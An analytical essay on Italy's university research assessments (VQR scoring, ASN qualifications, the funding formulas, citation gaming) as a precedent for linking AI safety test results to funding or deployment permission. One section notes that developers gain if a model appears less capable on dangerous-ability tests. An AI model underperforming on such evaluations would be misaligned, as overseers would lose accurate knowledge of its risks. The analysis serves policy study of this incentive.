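# Italy's research evaluations as a precedent for tying AI safety test results to funding or permission to deploy

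## Italy's research evaluations and why they bear on AI safety testing

Italy periodically scores its universities' research in the Valutazione della Qualità della Ricerca (VQR, "evaluation of research quality"), and the government uses the scores to divide part of the universities' public money. From 2012, Italy also required scholars to obtain the Abilitazione Scientifica Nazionale (ASN, "national scientific qualification") before applying for a post as associate or full professor. The assessment included thresholds for publications and citations. The public agency ANVUR runs the VQR and calculated the ASN thresholds. Parliament abolished the ASN in July 2026.

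Italy is therefore a well-documented case of what happens when a scored assessment starts to decide who gets money or who may do something. The same question now arises for artificial intelligence. Developers test their models for dangerous abilities, and some laws and proposals would make the results a condition for releasing a model or winning a contract. Supporters of such rules have reason to ask how developers will react. The comparison has limits because Italian professors are not AI companies, but they have worked under scores that carry consequences for more than a decade, and anyone can count their publications and citations.

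### What the reforms were meant to fix

Critics of Italian universities have long complained that professors gave jobs to relatives and protégés. Surnames offer a rough way to check. *Measuring nepotism through shared last names* (2011) examined all 61,340 Italian academics and looked for disciplines with fewer different surnames than chance would produce. Nine of 28 disciplines had significantly fewer, and they employed more than half of the country's professors. *Academic Dynasties* (Durante, Labartino and Perotti, 2011) compared the surnames in each department with those in the general population from 1988 to 2008. After Italy moved the hiring of professors from the national level to the universities in 1998, surname concentration rose in areas with low civic capital (roughly, weak habits of trust and public spirit) but not in areas with more of it.

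This evidence is indirect. Surnames cluster by region, and a professor's child may be better prepared for an academic career without any favoritism. The comparison with the general population accounts for regional clustering better than for differences in preparation. Both studies came out after Parliament passed its reform, so they did not prompt it, but they describe the system the reformers wanted to change.

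The other complaint concerned public money. Until 2009 the state's main annual grant, the ordinary fund (FFO), was based on a university's size and mix of disciplines and took no account of results, according to *When research assessment exercises leave room for opportunistic behavior* (2018). The fund supplied 56% of university income. Pier Mannuccio Mannucci, who sat on the medical panel of Italy's first national evaluation, wrote in *Apettando l'agenzia per la ricerca* when the results came out that the near-total absence of independent evaluation had always been among the main problems of Italian research. The education minister Mariastella Gelmini presented her reform bill as the end of *finanziamenti a pioggia*, money that falls on everyone like rain. Blitz Quotidiano's *Riforma universitaria gli studenti daranno i voti ai professori* reported that universities would keep their autonomy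 but badly run ones would receive less money.

The bill became Law 240/2010, the Italian Parliament's *Legge 30 dicembre 2010, n. 240* (2010). Its opening article ties the distribution of public resources to the evaluation of results. Article 13 provides for the premium share, the part of the ordinary fund that depends on performance, to grow each year by between 0.5% and 2% of the fund. Article 16 created the ASN and gave the decision on each candidate to one national committee per field, whose members the ministry would draw by lot from a list of full professors. The department that wanted to hire therefore no longer made the first judgment on a candidate, but universities still chose among those who qualified, and the qualification gave nobody a right to a post. Article 18 addresses the crudest form of favouritism without using scores, by barring candidates who are related, up to the fourth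 degree, to a professor in the hiring department or to the university's rector, director general or board members.

### The timeline

The first national evaluation was the Valutazione Triennale della Ricerca (VTR, "three-year research evaluation"), which covered work from 2001 to 2003. According to the original documents, the ministry issued the founding decree in December 2003, and panels of experts worked from February to December 2005. The ministry's evaluation committee, CIVR, presented the panels' results on 26 January 2006 in *VTR 2001-2003* (2006), and the final report followed in February 2007. *Metrics and peer review agreement at the institutional level* (2020) dates the evaluation to 2006, the year of the panels' results, while Celletti (2026), in *The Italian research evaluation and the international context*, dates it to 2007, the year of the final report.

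The VTR was a modest exercise in which 102 institutions, 77 of them universities, chose which works to submit, and panels judged 17,329 works. Lippi and Peracchi (2007) noted the prospect of linking the results to funding, but the government first used them to allocate money in 2009, and then only for 2.2% of the total.

ANVUR's origin also spans several years. A decree of October 2006 provided for the agency, but it came into being only in 2011, according to a Court of Auditors report among the papers of the Camera dei deputati, the lower house of Parliament. CIVR received orders in March 2010 to run a second evaluation, for 2004 to 2008, but the exercise stalled while the government was setting up the new agency. ANVUR's board took office on 2 May 2011, inherited the task, and extended the period to 2010 under a new ministerial decree, according to ANVUR's *Valutazione della Qualità della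 Ricerca 2004-2010* (2013). The call for the first VQR went out on 7 November 2011. Institutions submitted 184,920 works, more than ten times the number in the VTR.

| Exercise | What it covered | When it ran |
|---|---|---|
| VTR | Research of 2001–2003 | December 2003 to February 2007 |
| First VQR | Research of 2004–2010 | November 2011 to July 2013 |
| Second VQR | Research of 2011–2014 | 2015 to February 2017 |
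| Third VQR | Research of 2015–2019 | 2020 to 2022 |
| Fourth VQR | Research of 2020–2024 | Begun under a 2023 decree |
| ASN | Records of individual scholars | 2012 to 2026 |

A 2016 law set the five-year cycle of the later rounds, according to the University of Turin's *Research Quality Assessment (VQR)*. The dates for the third round come from ANVUR, and Research Professional News reports that the round's results were released in July 2023. The Italian Parliament's *Legge 16 luglio 2026, n. 129* (2026) replaces the ASN with requirements that candidates declare they meet, but the old provisions apply until the ministry has defined the new ones.

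### The vocabulary of research assessment

A publication gains a citation when another publication lists it among its sources. Research evaluators treat many citations as a sign that other researchers found the work useful. A bibliometric indicator is a number computed from publications or citations.

When the same chemist wrote both battery articles, the citation is a self-citation. Researchers who build on their earlier results have to cite them, so self-citation is not improper in itself. It becomes a concern when the number of self-citations rises without a change in the research to explain it. Definitions of self-citation vary, and the choice can change a result considerably. Celletti reports that for the fourth VQR, ANVUR counted only citations by the author to whom an institution had attached the work. Other counts include citations by any co-author, which gives a higher figure.

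The h-index combines output and citations in one number. It is the largest number *h* such that a scholar has *h* papers with at least *h* citations each. Suppose a scholar has five papers, cited 10, 8, 5, 4 and 4 times. All five have at least four citations, but only three have at least five, so the h-index is 4. If the scholar writes a sixth paper that cites each of the last two once, the counts for the first five become 10, 8, 5, 5 and 5, and the index rises to 5. Two more citations to the most-cited paper would not have changed the index. Well-placed self-citations can therefore raise an h-index by a larger percentage than they raise the scholar's total citations.

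Peer review is judgment by independent experts. Journals use it to select articles and funders use it to select projects. *Peer review for the evaluation of the academic research* discusses its use in assessing whole universities and institutes. In the VTR, for example, at least two experts assessed every submitted work before a panel decided its grade.

Under performance-based research funding, a government divides money among institutions according to how well their research scores. In the simplest version, if two universities of equal size share €100 million and score 0.6 and 0.4, they receive €60 million and €40 million. Many countries have built such systems since the 1990s. Italy's first evaluation, the VTR, began seventeen years after Britain's first (Costantini 2011, *The first Italian research assessment exercise*).

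### Goodhart's law

The standard worry about all such systems is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who was writing about British monetary policy. Officials had seen that certain measures of the money supply moved with the wider economy, and hoped to steer the economy by controlling those measures. Goodhart warned, in a passage quoted in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018), that a regularity observed in past statistics "will tend to collapse" when officials use it to steer events.

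Most people know a shorter version: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Parker, Parsons and Azevedo, in *Goodhart's Law*, trace this wording to the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern in 1997. Her paper was about audit in British universities, as Unintended Consequences' *A New Morality of Attainment (Goodhart's Law)* points out, so the popular form of the law was about academics from the start.

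The original wording is the more useful of the two. Suppose there is an observed regularity that citation counts track research quality tolerably well while nobody's career depends on them. Once a ministry makes promotion depend on the counts, scholars have a reason to collect citations in ways that do not involve better research, and the counts become a less reliable measure of quality. Raising a score without raising the quality it is meant to measure is gaming. But Goodhart wrote "tend to", and his law does not specify how much gaming a given rule will produce. A threshold may also push some people to do more and better work, and a score can become less informative without becoming useless. A country's actual record is more useful than the maxim for estimating how much gaming occurs.

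The Italian evaluators were aware that measurement has limits. The first page of ANVUR's 2013 report carries two mottoes, a line attributed to Lord Kelvin about measuring in order to improve and one from the sociologist William Cameron that begins "Not everything that can be counted counts".

### Safety evaluations, and two ways to attach consequences

An AI safety evaluation tests whether an AI model has dangerous abilities, behaves badly or is easy to misuse. Testers might give a model a series of hacking tasks and record how many it completes, or send it requests for help with a crime and count how often it refuses. When results have consequences, a developer with a good result can release the model on schedule, sell it to cautious customers and avoid the cost of extra safeguards. A bad result can mean delay, restrictions, a lost contract or public embarrassment. In a test of dangerous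 abilities, a low score is the good result, so the developer gains if the model appears less capable than it is.

A score can be linked to funding or to permission. Under a funding link, the score changes how much money an organisation receives. The VQR creates such a link. The performance share of university funding rose from 2.2% in 2009 to 16% by 2014, and the third round helped to assign up to 30% of universities' basic budgets, according to Research Professional News. Under a permission link, the score determines whether someone may do something. The ASN created one, since a scholar without the qualification could not apply for a professorship through the ordinary procedure. A government would create a funding link if it paid an AI developer more for better safety scores, and a permission link if it forbade the release of models that failed a test.

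In Italy the two links also affected different parties, with funding tied to universities and permission tied to individual scholars. The VQR scores institutions, and ANVUR insisted in 2013 that nobody should use the results to judge individuals. It had good reasons: universities had picked the works to suit the institution's score, three works in seven years say little about one person's output, and the method ignored how much each co-author had contributed. The money also goes to the university. *The different responses of universities to introduction of performance-based research funding* (2021) records the objection that the university need not pass it on to the professors who earned it, or even spend it on research. A single professor who padded a bibliography could therefore expect little from the funding link, but a scholar just below an ASN threshold who gained a few citations got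 the whole benefit personally.

That is a reason to expect the ASN to have had the stronger effect on individual citation habits, but this is hard to confirm because Italy introduced both links at nearly the same time. ANVUR opened the first VQR in November 2011, the first ASN round came in 2012, and in 2013 the ministry divided 13% of the ordinary fund according to the new assessment. Heavy cuts to university budgets had come shortly before. If Italian citation patterns changed around 2012, the date alone cannot identify the cause.

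Comparing full professors with junior scholars helps somewhat to separate the effects of the ASN from those of the VQR. Full professors had no further promotion to seek, but their work counted in the VQR like everyone else's, so a change confined to junior scholars would point to the ASN. The comparison is imperfect because, under Article 16, full professors who wanted to sit on the ASN committees needed a record that met the criteria for their own rank, which gave some of them a reason to watch their indicators too.

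## How the VQR scores research and how reliable the scores are

A university's VQR result is essentially the average score of the works it submits. The reliability of that average depends on which works the university picks and how well a panel can tell good work from mediocre work.

### One paper in the first VQR

For the first VQR, each permanent researcher at a university had to submit three works from 2004 to 2010, and researchers at other institutes had to submit six. Each work went to a panel for its field, so a chemist's article went to the chemistry panel. There were 14 panels, with 450 experts in total, and they placed each work in one of four merit classes that the ministry had set by decree. *Do they agree?* (Baccini and De Nicolao, 2016) explains that each class represented a slice of a supposed worldwide ranking of research in the field. The fourth VQR, for 2020 to 2024, has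 five classes, which are not defined as slices of a ranking.

| Score | First VQR (2004–2010) | Fourth VQR (2020–2024) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Excellent: top 20% of the world's research in the field | Exceptional |
| 0.8 | Good: next 20% | Excellent |
| 0.5 | Acceptable: next 10% | Standard: meets international standards |
| 0.2 | (no such class) | Sufficient: meets national standards |
| 0 | Limited: bottom half | Poor or not acceptable, including missing works |
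| −0.5 | Missing work | (none) |
| −1 | Type of work the rules did not admit | (none) |
| −2 | Fraud or plagiarism | (none) |

Negative scores were averaged in with the rest. A small department that had to submit ten works but submitted only nine, of which four were excellent, three good, one acceptable and one limited, would have a total of 4 + 2.4 + 0.5 + 0 − 0.5 = 6.4 and an average of 0.64. If it had submitted any admissible tenth paper, however weak, its average would have been at least 0.69. A plagiarised paper would have cancelled the points from two excellent ones.

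Nobody has ranked the world's chemistry papers by quality, and Baccini and De Nicolao think the scale has no practical meaning. In the sciences, medicine and most of engineering, ANVUR instead used existing rankings of articles by citations and of journals by impact factor, which is the average number of citations that a journal's recent articles receive in a year. It divided both rankings at the same points as the merit classes (top 20%, next 20%, next 10%, bottom half), separately for each subject and year of publication. Combining the four citation bands with the four journal bands gave a grid of 16 squares, and each panel assigned a merit class to each square.

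If an article's citations by the end of 2011 put it in the top 20% for its subject and year, and its journal was also in the top 20%, the article was rated excellent and scored 1. Because the two rankings agreed, no reviewer had to read it.

Now suppose hardly anyone had cited the same article. Its journal band would indicate the best class and its citation band the worst. The panel's grid marked such combinations "IR", for informed review, and the article went to anonymous reviewers, who received its bibliographic details, its citation count and the journal's impact factor. They could choose the class indicated by the journal, the one indicated by the citations or one in between, so its score could be anything from 0 to 1. Reviewers also judged books and other works outside journals, and nearly everything in the humanities, law and the social sciences. Economics and statistics had their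 own rule, which gave each article the class of its journal.

Baccini and De Nicolao count at least 48 different grids. Citations and impact factors are also more closely correlated in some fields than in others, which made the top classes easier to reach in some subjects. In 2014, ANVUR published a second set of scores that corrected for differences between fields within the same area.

### Did the algorithm and the reviewers agree?

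Using two methods in one exercise creates a problem even if each method is sound. If reviewers were stricter than the algorithm, a university whose papers often landed in the conflicting squares would lose points for reasons unrelated to quality. The second VQR also combined the methods, so the problem applies to two rounds of funding.

ANVUR tested for it. It drew a random sample of 9,199 from the 99,005 journal articles in the ten areas that used citations or journal rankings, and had them graded both ways. It then calculated Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement between two raters:

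*κ* = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of cases on which the raters agree, and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. If two methods put 50% of papers in the same class and chance would produce 30%, kappa is 0.2/0.7, or about 0.29. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. ANVUR used a weighted version, which counts two ratings as partial agreement if they are close (excellent and good) and as no agreement if they are at opposite ends of the scale (excellent and limited).

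Over the whole sample, kappa was 0.32 with evenly spaced weights and 0.38 with weights that ANVUR derived from the VQR's classes. With the even weights, kappa ranged from 0.16 in industrial and information engineering to 0.33 in biology, except in economics and statistics, where it was 0.54. ANVUR described the agreement as good in every area and concluded that it was "more than adequate" and fully justified the use of both methods.

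Baccini, an economist at Siena, and De Nicolao, an engineer at Pavia, reached the opposite conclusion from the same numbers. They compared the kappas with five published guides to interpreting them. A value of 0.32 is "fair" in two of the guides, "poor" in another and "unacceptable" in the remaining two. The guides are conventions and they disagree, so the labels settle little, but ANVUR's description is more favourable than any of these labels. Baccini and De Nicolao also make a mistake when they interpret these kappas as meaning that the methods agreed on about a third of the papers. Kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce, so the raw rate of agreement must have been higher.

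Their account of economics is more damaging. The high agreement there, a kappa of 0.54, may reflect how the experiment was run rather than a clear view among economists of which journals are good. In other fields, reviewers could not tell whether they had been sent an article for the experiment or because its citations and journal conflicted. In economics, journal articles went to reviewers only for the experiment, so reviewers could work out why they had received one. They also had the panel's journal list, which determined the bibliometric grade. After the reviewers had reported, two panel members formed a "consensus group" and decided the final peer-review grade. Baccini and De Nicolao calculate that these groups, not the reviewers, decided the grades of at least 326 of the 590 articles. Because people who knew one grade were setting the other, the agreement is weak evidence that independent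 reviewers would have reached the algorithm's answer.

*Errors and secret data in the Italian research assessment exercise* (Baccini and De Nicolao, 2017) describes a 2017 reply from researchers defending the experiment. They conceded that agreement between the algorithm and the reviewers was "poor to fair" but added that it was, on average, higher than the agreement between two reviewers of the same paper. This is a much better defence than the original one. If two experts disagree about an article as often as an expert and an algorithm do, the low agreement shows that single papers are hard to grade, and replacing the algorithm with more reviewers would not obviously help.

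The comparison somewhat favours the algorithm, because the peer-review grade in the experiment combined two reviewers' opinions and was therefore steadier than either opinion alone. The algorithm was compared with this combined grade, while each reviewer was compared with another single reviewer. Baccini and De Nicolao suggest comparing a single reviewer with the combined grade, but that favours the reviewer, whose own opinion is part of it. A cleaner test would be whether the algorithm agrees with one reviewer as well as a second reviewer does. Nobody outside ANVUR could check this, because in 2017 the agency had still not released the underlying grades, which De Nicolao and Baccini had requested in February 2014.

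They also found that the experiment calculated its kappas from only 7,597 articles in the random sample, leaving out 1,602 that the algorithm had not classified because their citation and journal indicators conflicted. The share left out was 31% in mathematics and computer science and zero in economics. The omitted articles were not typical, since reviewers had put only 7.8% of them in the top class, against 16.6% of the full sample.

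Leaving out the articles that the algorithm did not grade is partly justified, because it did not grade such articles in the real exercise either, and a reviewer's grade cannot be compared with a missing one. But the experiment therefore compares the methods only on the easy cases, and agreement was modest even there. It cannot show that a university with many difficult cases was treated like a university with few. Kappa does not measure equal treatment directly either. Two methods can constantly disagree about individual papers yet give the same average grade, or agree fairly often while one is consistently a little harsher. The consistent difference is the greater concern when the grades are used to divide money.

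### Why whole universities are easier to score than papers

The VQR can misgrade individual papers as long as its averages are right. *Metrics and peer review agreement at the institutional level* compares metrics with reviewers' scores using data from the second VQR, in which 96 universities and 39 public research organisations submitted 118,036 works. Traag, Malgarini and Sarlo found that the two generally matched more closely for institutions than for single publications. In some fields, metrics matched reviewers' scores about as closely as two reviewers' scores matched each other. Two of the three researchers are affiliated with ANVUR, and Malgarini runs its research evaluation division, so the study is not an outside audit. However, closer agreement for institutions is to be expected, because random errors in individual scores partly cancel out when averaged.

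Suppose a panel's score for a single paper is typically off by 0.3, the distance between "good" and "acceptable" in the first VQR. If the errors are independent and as likely to be too high as too low, the typical error in an average score is 0.3 divided by the square root of the number of papers. That is 0.03 for 100 papers and 0.006 for 2,500, about what a mid-sized university submits. Two scoring methods can therefore disagree on one in three articles about batteries and still rank the same chemistry departments at the top.

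Scores are less reliable for smaller groups of papers. The score of a department with 25 papers has a typical error of 0.06, which is enough to change the ranking of departments of similar quality. The score of a single researcher with three papers is too unreliable to use, which is one more reason not to judge individuals by VQR results.

Averaging also doesn't remove errors that all point the same way. If citation counts undervalue applied research, each paper from a university that specialises in it will score slightly too low, and submitting more papers will make the university's average more precise but still too low. High agreement between reviewers and the algorithm on institutions' scores doesn't rule this out, because reviewers who see the citation counts may make the same errors.

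### What scoring only the best papers leaves out

Giovanni Abramo and Ciriaco Andrea D'Angelo, who have studied research measurement for many years, object to the submission rule itself. If one chemist publishes twenty excellent articles in seven years and another publishes three, each submits three and earns three points for the university. A university full of researchers like the first would therefore score no higher than one full of researchers like the second.

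Abramo and D'Angelo (2015), in *The VQR, Italy's second national research assessment*, tried to measure how much this matters. They simulated the ranking that the first VQR's own criteria would produce if every university had picked its papers as well as possible. They then compared it with rankings based on indicators they consider more appropriate, and with rankings based on each university's whole output in the Web of Science, a large database of publications and citations. They used the differences between the rankings to measure distortion. The assumption of perfect selection is generous to the VQR because it removes the errors universities make when they choose the wrong papers, leaving only the distortion that comes from the VQR's design.

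Abramo and D'Angelo's estimate of the distortion assumes that their own rankings are correct. A ranking of total output rewards volume, and a government may reasonably prefer to pay for a university's best work. ANVUR shares that preference, and for 2020 to 2024 it cut the average number of works assessed per researcher from 3 to 2.5 to stress quality over quantity. Abramo and D'Angelo think that a researcher who produces more good work with the same salary and laboratory has performed better, and that an evaluation of publicly funded universities should take this into account. I don't see how data could settle that disagreement, but anyone reading a VQR ranking should be able to see that it exists.

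Abramo and D'Angelo recommend improving the bibliometrics rather than using them less. Experts cannot read everything a university publishes, so an exercise built on peer review has to work from a small selection, whereas a database can cover all of it. In *On tit for tat* (2017), they disclose that one of them applied unsuccessfully for a seat on ANVUR's board in 2010 and again in 2015.

### The same paper in 2020–2024

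The fourth VQR relied more on peer review, and ANVUR dropped the fixed link between citations and merit classes. Each department must submit an average of 2.5 works per researcher, with one to four from each person. A productive researcher can therefore make up for a less productive colleague, but not for one who submits nothing, whose missing work scores zero.

The article goes to two members of the chemistry panel. Under ANVUR's *Valutazione della Qualità della Ricerca 2020-2024* (2026), each member works separately, without knowing who the other is, and either grades the article or passes it to an outside expert. The grader gives separate marks from 1 to 10 for originality, methodology and impact. In most of the sciences, graders can look at citation counts, along with the number of self-citations by any of the authors and by the submitting researcher alone, but they have no set formula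 for using these numbers. The two panel members then discuss the marks over a chat system and agree on a class. If they can't agree, a consensus group steps in.

A conversion table turns the average of the two reviewers' totals into a class. An article needs at least 28.5 out of 30 to be exceptional, 25.5 to be excellent, 21 to be standard and 17 to be sufficient, and a very low mark on one criterion can push it down a class. Suppose one reviewer gives the battery article 9, 9 and 8, and the other gives it 8 three times. The totals are 26 and 24, the average is 25, and the article is "standard" and scores 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. One more point from either reviewer on any criterion would raise the average to 25.5 and the score to 0.8. Any system of classes has thresholds like this, and over thousands of papers the lucky and unlucky cases should roughly balance, but a single paper can gain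 or lose 0.3 because of one point from one reviewer.

The workload is another reason for caution. The two-reviewer rule produced 373,080 reviews, and outside experts wrote only a fifth of them. The 686 members of the subject panels wrote the other nearly 300,000, or about 430 each. Outsiders did two thirds of the reviews in architecture and 0.3% in biology. A panel member with hundreds of articles to grade and citation counts on the screen could easily rely on the counts. In *The 2015–2019 VQR, Italy's Third National Research Assessment*, D'Angelo (2025) asked whether the previous round's informed peer review was really a do-it-yourself bibliometric exercise in the sciences and medicine.

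To calculate a university's result, ANVUR first divides the university's average score in each area by the national average for that area, so a value above 1 means better than average. ANVUR then combines these values, weighted by the university's mix of subjects, and multiplies the result by the university's share of all the works due. A university that owes 2% of the works and scores 5% above average gets 2.1%. Size therefore counts for far more than quality in the final number, and the ministry uses figures of this kind to divide the premium share.

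### The 2020–2024 results

The round covered 132 institutions (100 universities, 13 public research bodies and 19 organisations that volunteered) and 75,869 researchers. Panels graded 199,816 outputs. Of these, 13,276 came from recent PhD graduates working elsewhere and counted only toward a separate measure of research training. The institutions' own researchers were required to submit 187,059 outputs and submitted all but 519.

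Of the works due, 21% were exceptional, 41% excellent, 31% standard, 5% sufficient and 1% poor or missing, which gives an average score of about 0.71. These results don't show progress since the first VQR, because the top two classes were then meant for the best 40% of the world's research, and the classes are no longer defined by shares.

Panels also differed greatly in severity. Industrial and information engineering placed 79% of works in the top two classes, and medicine placed 27%. ANVUR warns against comparing areas, but its figures poorly fit its explanation that the shares tend to be high where citation data supported the reviewers and lower in the humanities and social sciences. The areas with citation data had 60% of works in the top two classes, and the others had 66%. The areas with citation data come out ahead, at 69%, only if medicine is left out. Dividing by the area average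 protects a university with a large medical school from the medical panel's severity. Newspapers favor raw averages, which offer no such protection.

In most institutions, people hired or promoted during the period scored higher than those who had stayed in the same post. ANVUR cautiously takes this as a sign of renewal, and it may be. But universities hire and promote people partly for their publications, so this group would probably score higher even if nothing were improving.

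### Are Italian universities converging?

ANVUR's report also compares all four VQRs, and the universities' average scores are closer to the mean in the later rounds, especially the latest. According to D'Angelo (2026), in *La Vqr e quella convergenza tra atenei che forse non c'è*, ANVUR interprets this as greater cohesion and a gradual narrowing of the gaps in quality. D'Angelo offers other explanations: noise in the grading, a weaker ability to tell good performance from bad, and universities having learned to adapt to the rules.

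Random scoring errors can make universities look more alike, even when each university's average covers many papers. Such errors cancel out only if they are as likely to raise a score as to lower it. That isn't so on a scale with a top and a bottom, where a reviewer's mistake can only lower the score of an exceptional paper or raise the score of a poor one. Suppose two universities deserve averages of 0.8 and 0.6, and a quarter of all papers receive a score unrelated to their quality, averaging 0.7. The universities will then score 0.775 and 0.625. The gap between them shrinks by a quarter, from 0.2 to 0.15, and assessing more papers would not restore it.

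Selecting which papers to submit could have a similar effect. A weaker university may have enough good papers to fill its quota and differ from a stronger one mainly in the papers that neither submits. This alone would not make the gap shrink over time, since the quota fell only from three works per researcher in the first round to 2.5 in the fourth. Learning to select better would shrink it, because a university that chose badly in 2012 had more to gain from choosing well in 2025 than one that chose well from the start.

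Universities may also really be converging, and the 2020–2024 results allow a rough check that avoids comparing rounds with different rules. If weaker universities are catching up through recruitment, the gaps should be smaller among recently hired and promoted staff than among those who stayed in the same post. The gap between Bologna and Bari is 0.07 for the first group and 0.11 for the second. Across the ten largest universities, however, the gap between the highest and lowest averages is almost the same for both groups, at 0.13 and 0.14. This is only weak support for real convergence, especially as the averages don't account for differences in subject mix.

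ANVUR itself cautions that the rounds are not always fully comparable because the method changed between them. A better test would apply one fixed measure to everything the universities published in each period. If the gaps narrowed on that measure too, D'Angelo's explanations would be much less convincing.

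## How VQR scores become university funding

In 2026 the ordinary fund came to €9.37 billion, and most of it had little to do with research scores. The ministry for universities and research (MUR) set the year's rules in MUR's *Criteri di ripartizione del Fondo per il finanziamento ordinario (FFO)* (2026), which divides the money like this:

| Part of the fund | € million | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
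| Standard cost | 2,580 | Student numbers and a standard cost per student |
| Historical share | 1,421 | What each university received before |
| Premium share | 2,540 | Performance, mainly VQR results |
| Equalisation | 140 | Correcting imbalances and limiting yearly changes |
| Special hiring and research plans | 859 | Separate rules for each plan |
| Student support | 584 | Scholarships, fee waivers, disability services |
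| Departments of Excellence | 271 | A competition between departments |
| Everything else | 970 | Mostly pay rises, past hiring plans and special institutions |

The premium share is 27% of this total. The ministry puts it at about 30% because it excludes student support and some other earmarked money from the calculation. It allocates 60% of the premium share according to VQR results. Another 20% rewards good recruitment, which the ministry also measures with VQR scores, counting only the people a university hired or promoted in 2020–2024. The last 20% depends on other performance indicators. The ministry therefore distributes €2.03 billion, or 22% of the fund, on the basis of VQR scores.

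A 2008 decree-law reserved at least 7% of the fund for performance from 2009, though VTR results determined the allocation of only part of this premium share. The 2010 reform provided for the share to grow slowly. A 2013 law replaced that with a steeper schedule of at least 16% in 2014, 18% in 2015 and 20% in 2016, then at least two more points a year up to a maximum of 30%. At the minimum pace, the share would have reached the maximum in 2021. The same law reserved at least three fifths of the premium share for VQR results and one fifth for recruitment. Growth has now nearly stopped. Il Sole 24 Ore's *9.41 billion for universities* puts the premium share at €2.5 billion in 2025 and €2.54 billion in 2026.

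### The formula

Six small graduate schools compete for their own €48 million of the premium share. For the other state universities, the part that follows the VQR results directly is €1,495 million, and each university receives

*M* = €1,495 million × (0.85*Q* + 0.05*D* + 0.05*K* + 0.05*G*)

Each letter in the brackets is the university's share of a national total:

- *Q* is its share of the research works due in the VQR, adjusted for quality.
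- *D* is the same kind of share for works by people who earned their PhD at the university between 2017 and 2023, wherever they work now.
- *K* reflects how a panel scored the university's case studies of public benefit, such as technology transfer or public health.
- *G* reflects the money it won in international research competitions.

Nearly everything depends on *Q*, which ANVUR calculates as *Q* = *H* × *R*. *H* is the number of works the university owes divided by the number that all universities owe. *R* is its relative quality:

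*R* = Σ *z*ⱼ × (*I*ⱼ / *A*ⱼ)

Here *I*ⱼ is the university's average score in field *j*, *A*ⱼ is the national average in that field, and *z*ⱼ is the fraction of the university's works in that field. A university with average scores in every field has an *R* of 1 and receives money in proportion to its size.

The weights change from year to year. *Il Gattopardo all'università* (Bellocchi, Travaglini and Vidoli, 2026) reports that in 2025 they were 0.90 for *Q*, 0.05 each for *D* and *K*, and zero for international projects. The minister signed the 2026 decree on 29 July 2026, almost four months after ANVUR approved the results. A university choosing which works to submit in early 2025 knew that good scores would bring money, but not exactly how much.

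### What a better score is worth

The University of Verona, with about 22,500 students, is a reasonable medium-sized example. MUR's *Quadro generale delle assegnazioni* (2026) gives it 1.49% of the VQR money (€22.2 million) and a further €7.3 million for recruitment. Its main grant is €121.3 million, counting the base, premium and equalisation money and the special plans.

If the panels had scored all of Verona's works 1% higher, its average would have risen from about 0.70 to 0.707. *Q* accounts for roughly 85% of the €22.2 million, so the VQR part would have grown by about €189,000. The recruitment part would have grown by about €73,000. Verona's higher scores would also have raised the national average slightly, reducing the gain by a few thousand euros. In total, the university would have gained about €260,000 a year, or 0.2% of its main grant. If every other university had also improved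 by 1%, Verona would have gained nothing.

The value of one paper is harder to estimate. Dividing 85% of the €1,495 million by the 187,059 works due gives about €6,800 a year for a work of average quality. Moving one article from "standard" (0.5) to "excellent" (0.8) is then worth about €2,900 a year. This estimate is low because the 187,059 works include those of research institutes and private universities, which get none of this money. If state universities owed 80% of the works, the better grade would be worth about €3,600 a year.

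The formula divides each score by the field's national average, so an extra point brings in more money in fields where panels score more harshly. On the low estimate, the same step from "standard" to "excellent" brings about €3,900 in medicine, where the average score is 0.52, and about €2,600 in industrial and information engineering, where it is 0.79. The paper counts again in the recruitment money if the university hired or promoted the author during the period, and a third time if the author is a professor who came from outside.

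A VQR result normally lasts until the next one, so the better grade might bring the university €15,000 to €18,000 over five years.

### Floors and ceilings

The 2013 law also bars the premium rules from cutting a university's grant by more than 5% in a year. For 2026 the ministry held the change in each university's main grant between 0% and +5%, so no university could lose money, whatever its scores.

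Before any adjustment, Verona was due €2.4 million more than in 2025. The ministry then took back a net €1.1 million, mostly to top up universities below the floor, leaving Verona with an increase of €1.3 million. The University of L'Aquila was due €713,000 less than in 2025, and the ministry made up the difference.

A 1% better score would have raised L'Aquila's score-based funding by about €180,000, but its top-up would have shrunk by the same amount. L'Aquila would have needed scores about 4% higher before it received any more money overall in 2026.

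According to Il Sole 24 Ore, 30 of the 61 state universities received exactly the same amount as in 2025, and five reached the 5% cap on increases. A slightly better or worse VQR score would not have changed the 2026 grants of these 35. Verona's increase was between zero and 5%, so it would have kept its €260,000.

The changes in funding were also small next to the €2.03 billion nominally allocated by VQR scores. Bringing every university up to the floor cost €52.8 million. The grants covered by the band grew by €82 million in total, about 1%. No university received a smaller grant in the first year of new VQR results than the year before, so the whole increase came from growth in the fund.

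The floor also protects universities from losses not caused by bad research scores. Without it, the University of Siena would have lost €10.5 million, or 9% of its grant, the largest loss in euros of any university. Siena receives 1.33% of the VQR money but only 1.06% of the money for standard student costs, so its research scores were hardly the main cause. A top-up can also help a university in the next round, because the historical share depends partly on the previous year's equalisation money.

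The scores still matter to a university on the floor, because a better score brings it closer to the point where further improvement raises its funding, and a future minister could return to the 5% loss that the law allows. But a rector planning only for 2026 had more to gain from the rectors' conference, which backed the floor, than from a small improvement in research quality.

### Why 28 universities went down

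In spring 2026, after ANVUR released its first aggregate results, newspapers reported that almost half of the state universities had done worse than before. Bruno's *University research, 28 out of 61 universities risk premium funding cuts* reports that *Q* fell between the round for 2015–2019 and the new VQR at 28 of the 61, including Rome's Sapienza, Naples Federico II, Padua, Florence and Pisa.

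*Q* fell at 28 of the 61 universities, but this is almost no evidence of whether Italian research got better or worse. ANVUR states that the indicator adds up to 100 across each group of comparable institutions, so if one university's share rises, another's has to fall, even if both are doing better research than five years ago. If all 61 improved equally, no share would change. If the changes were random, about half would fall, close to the 46% that did.

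A university's *Q* can also fall while its relative quality rises. This happened at Sapienza and Florence, where Bruno attributes the decline to the number of works each university had to submit, which depends on the size of its teaching staff. Padua tied for first in quality among state universities, but its *Q* also fell.

Despite fears of cuts, Sapienza, Federico II, Florence and Pisa received the same grants as in 2025, and Padua's grant rose by 3%, or €11.5 million. Other parts of the grant must have more than offset Padua's lower *Q*.

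### Departments of Excellence

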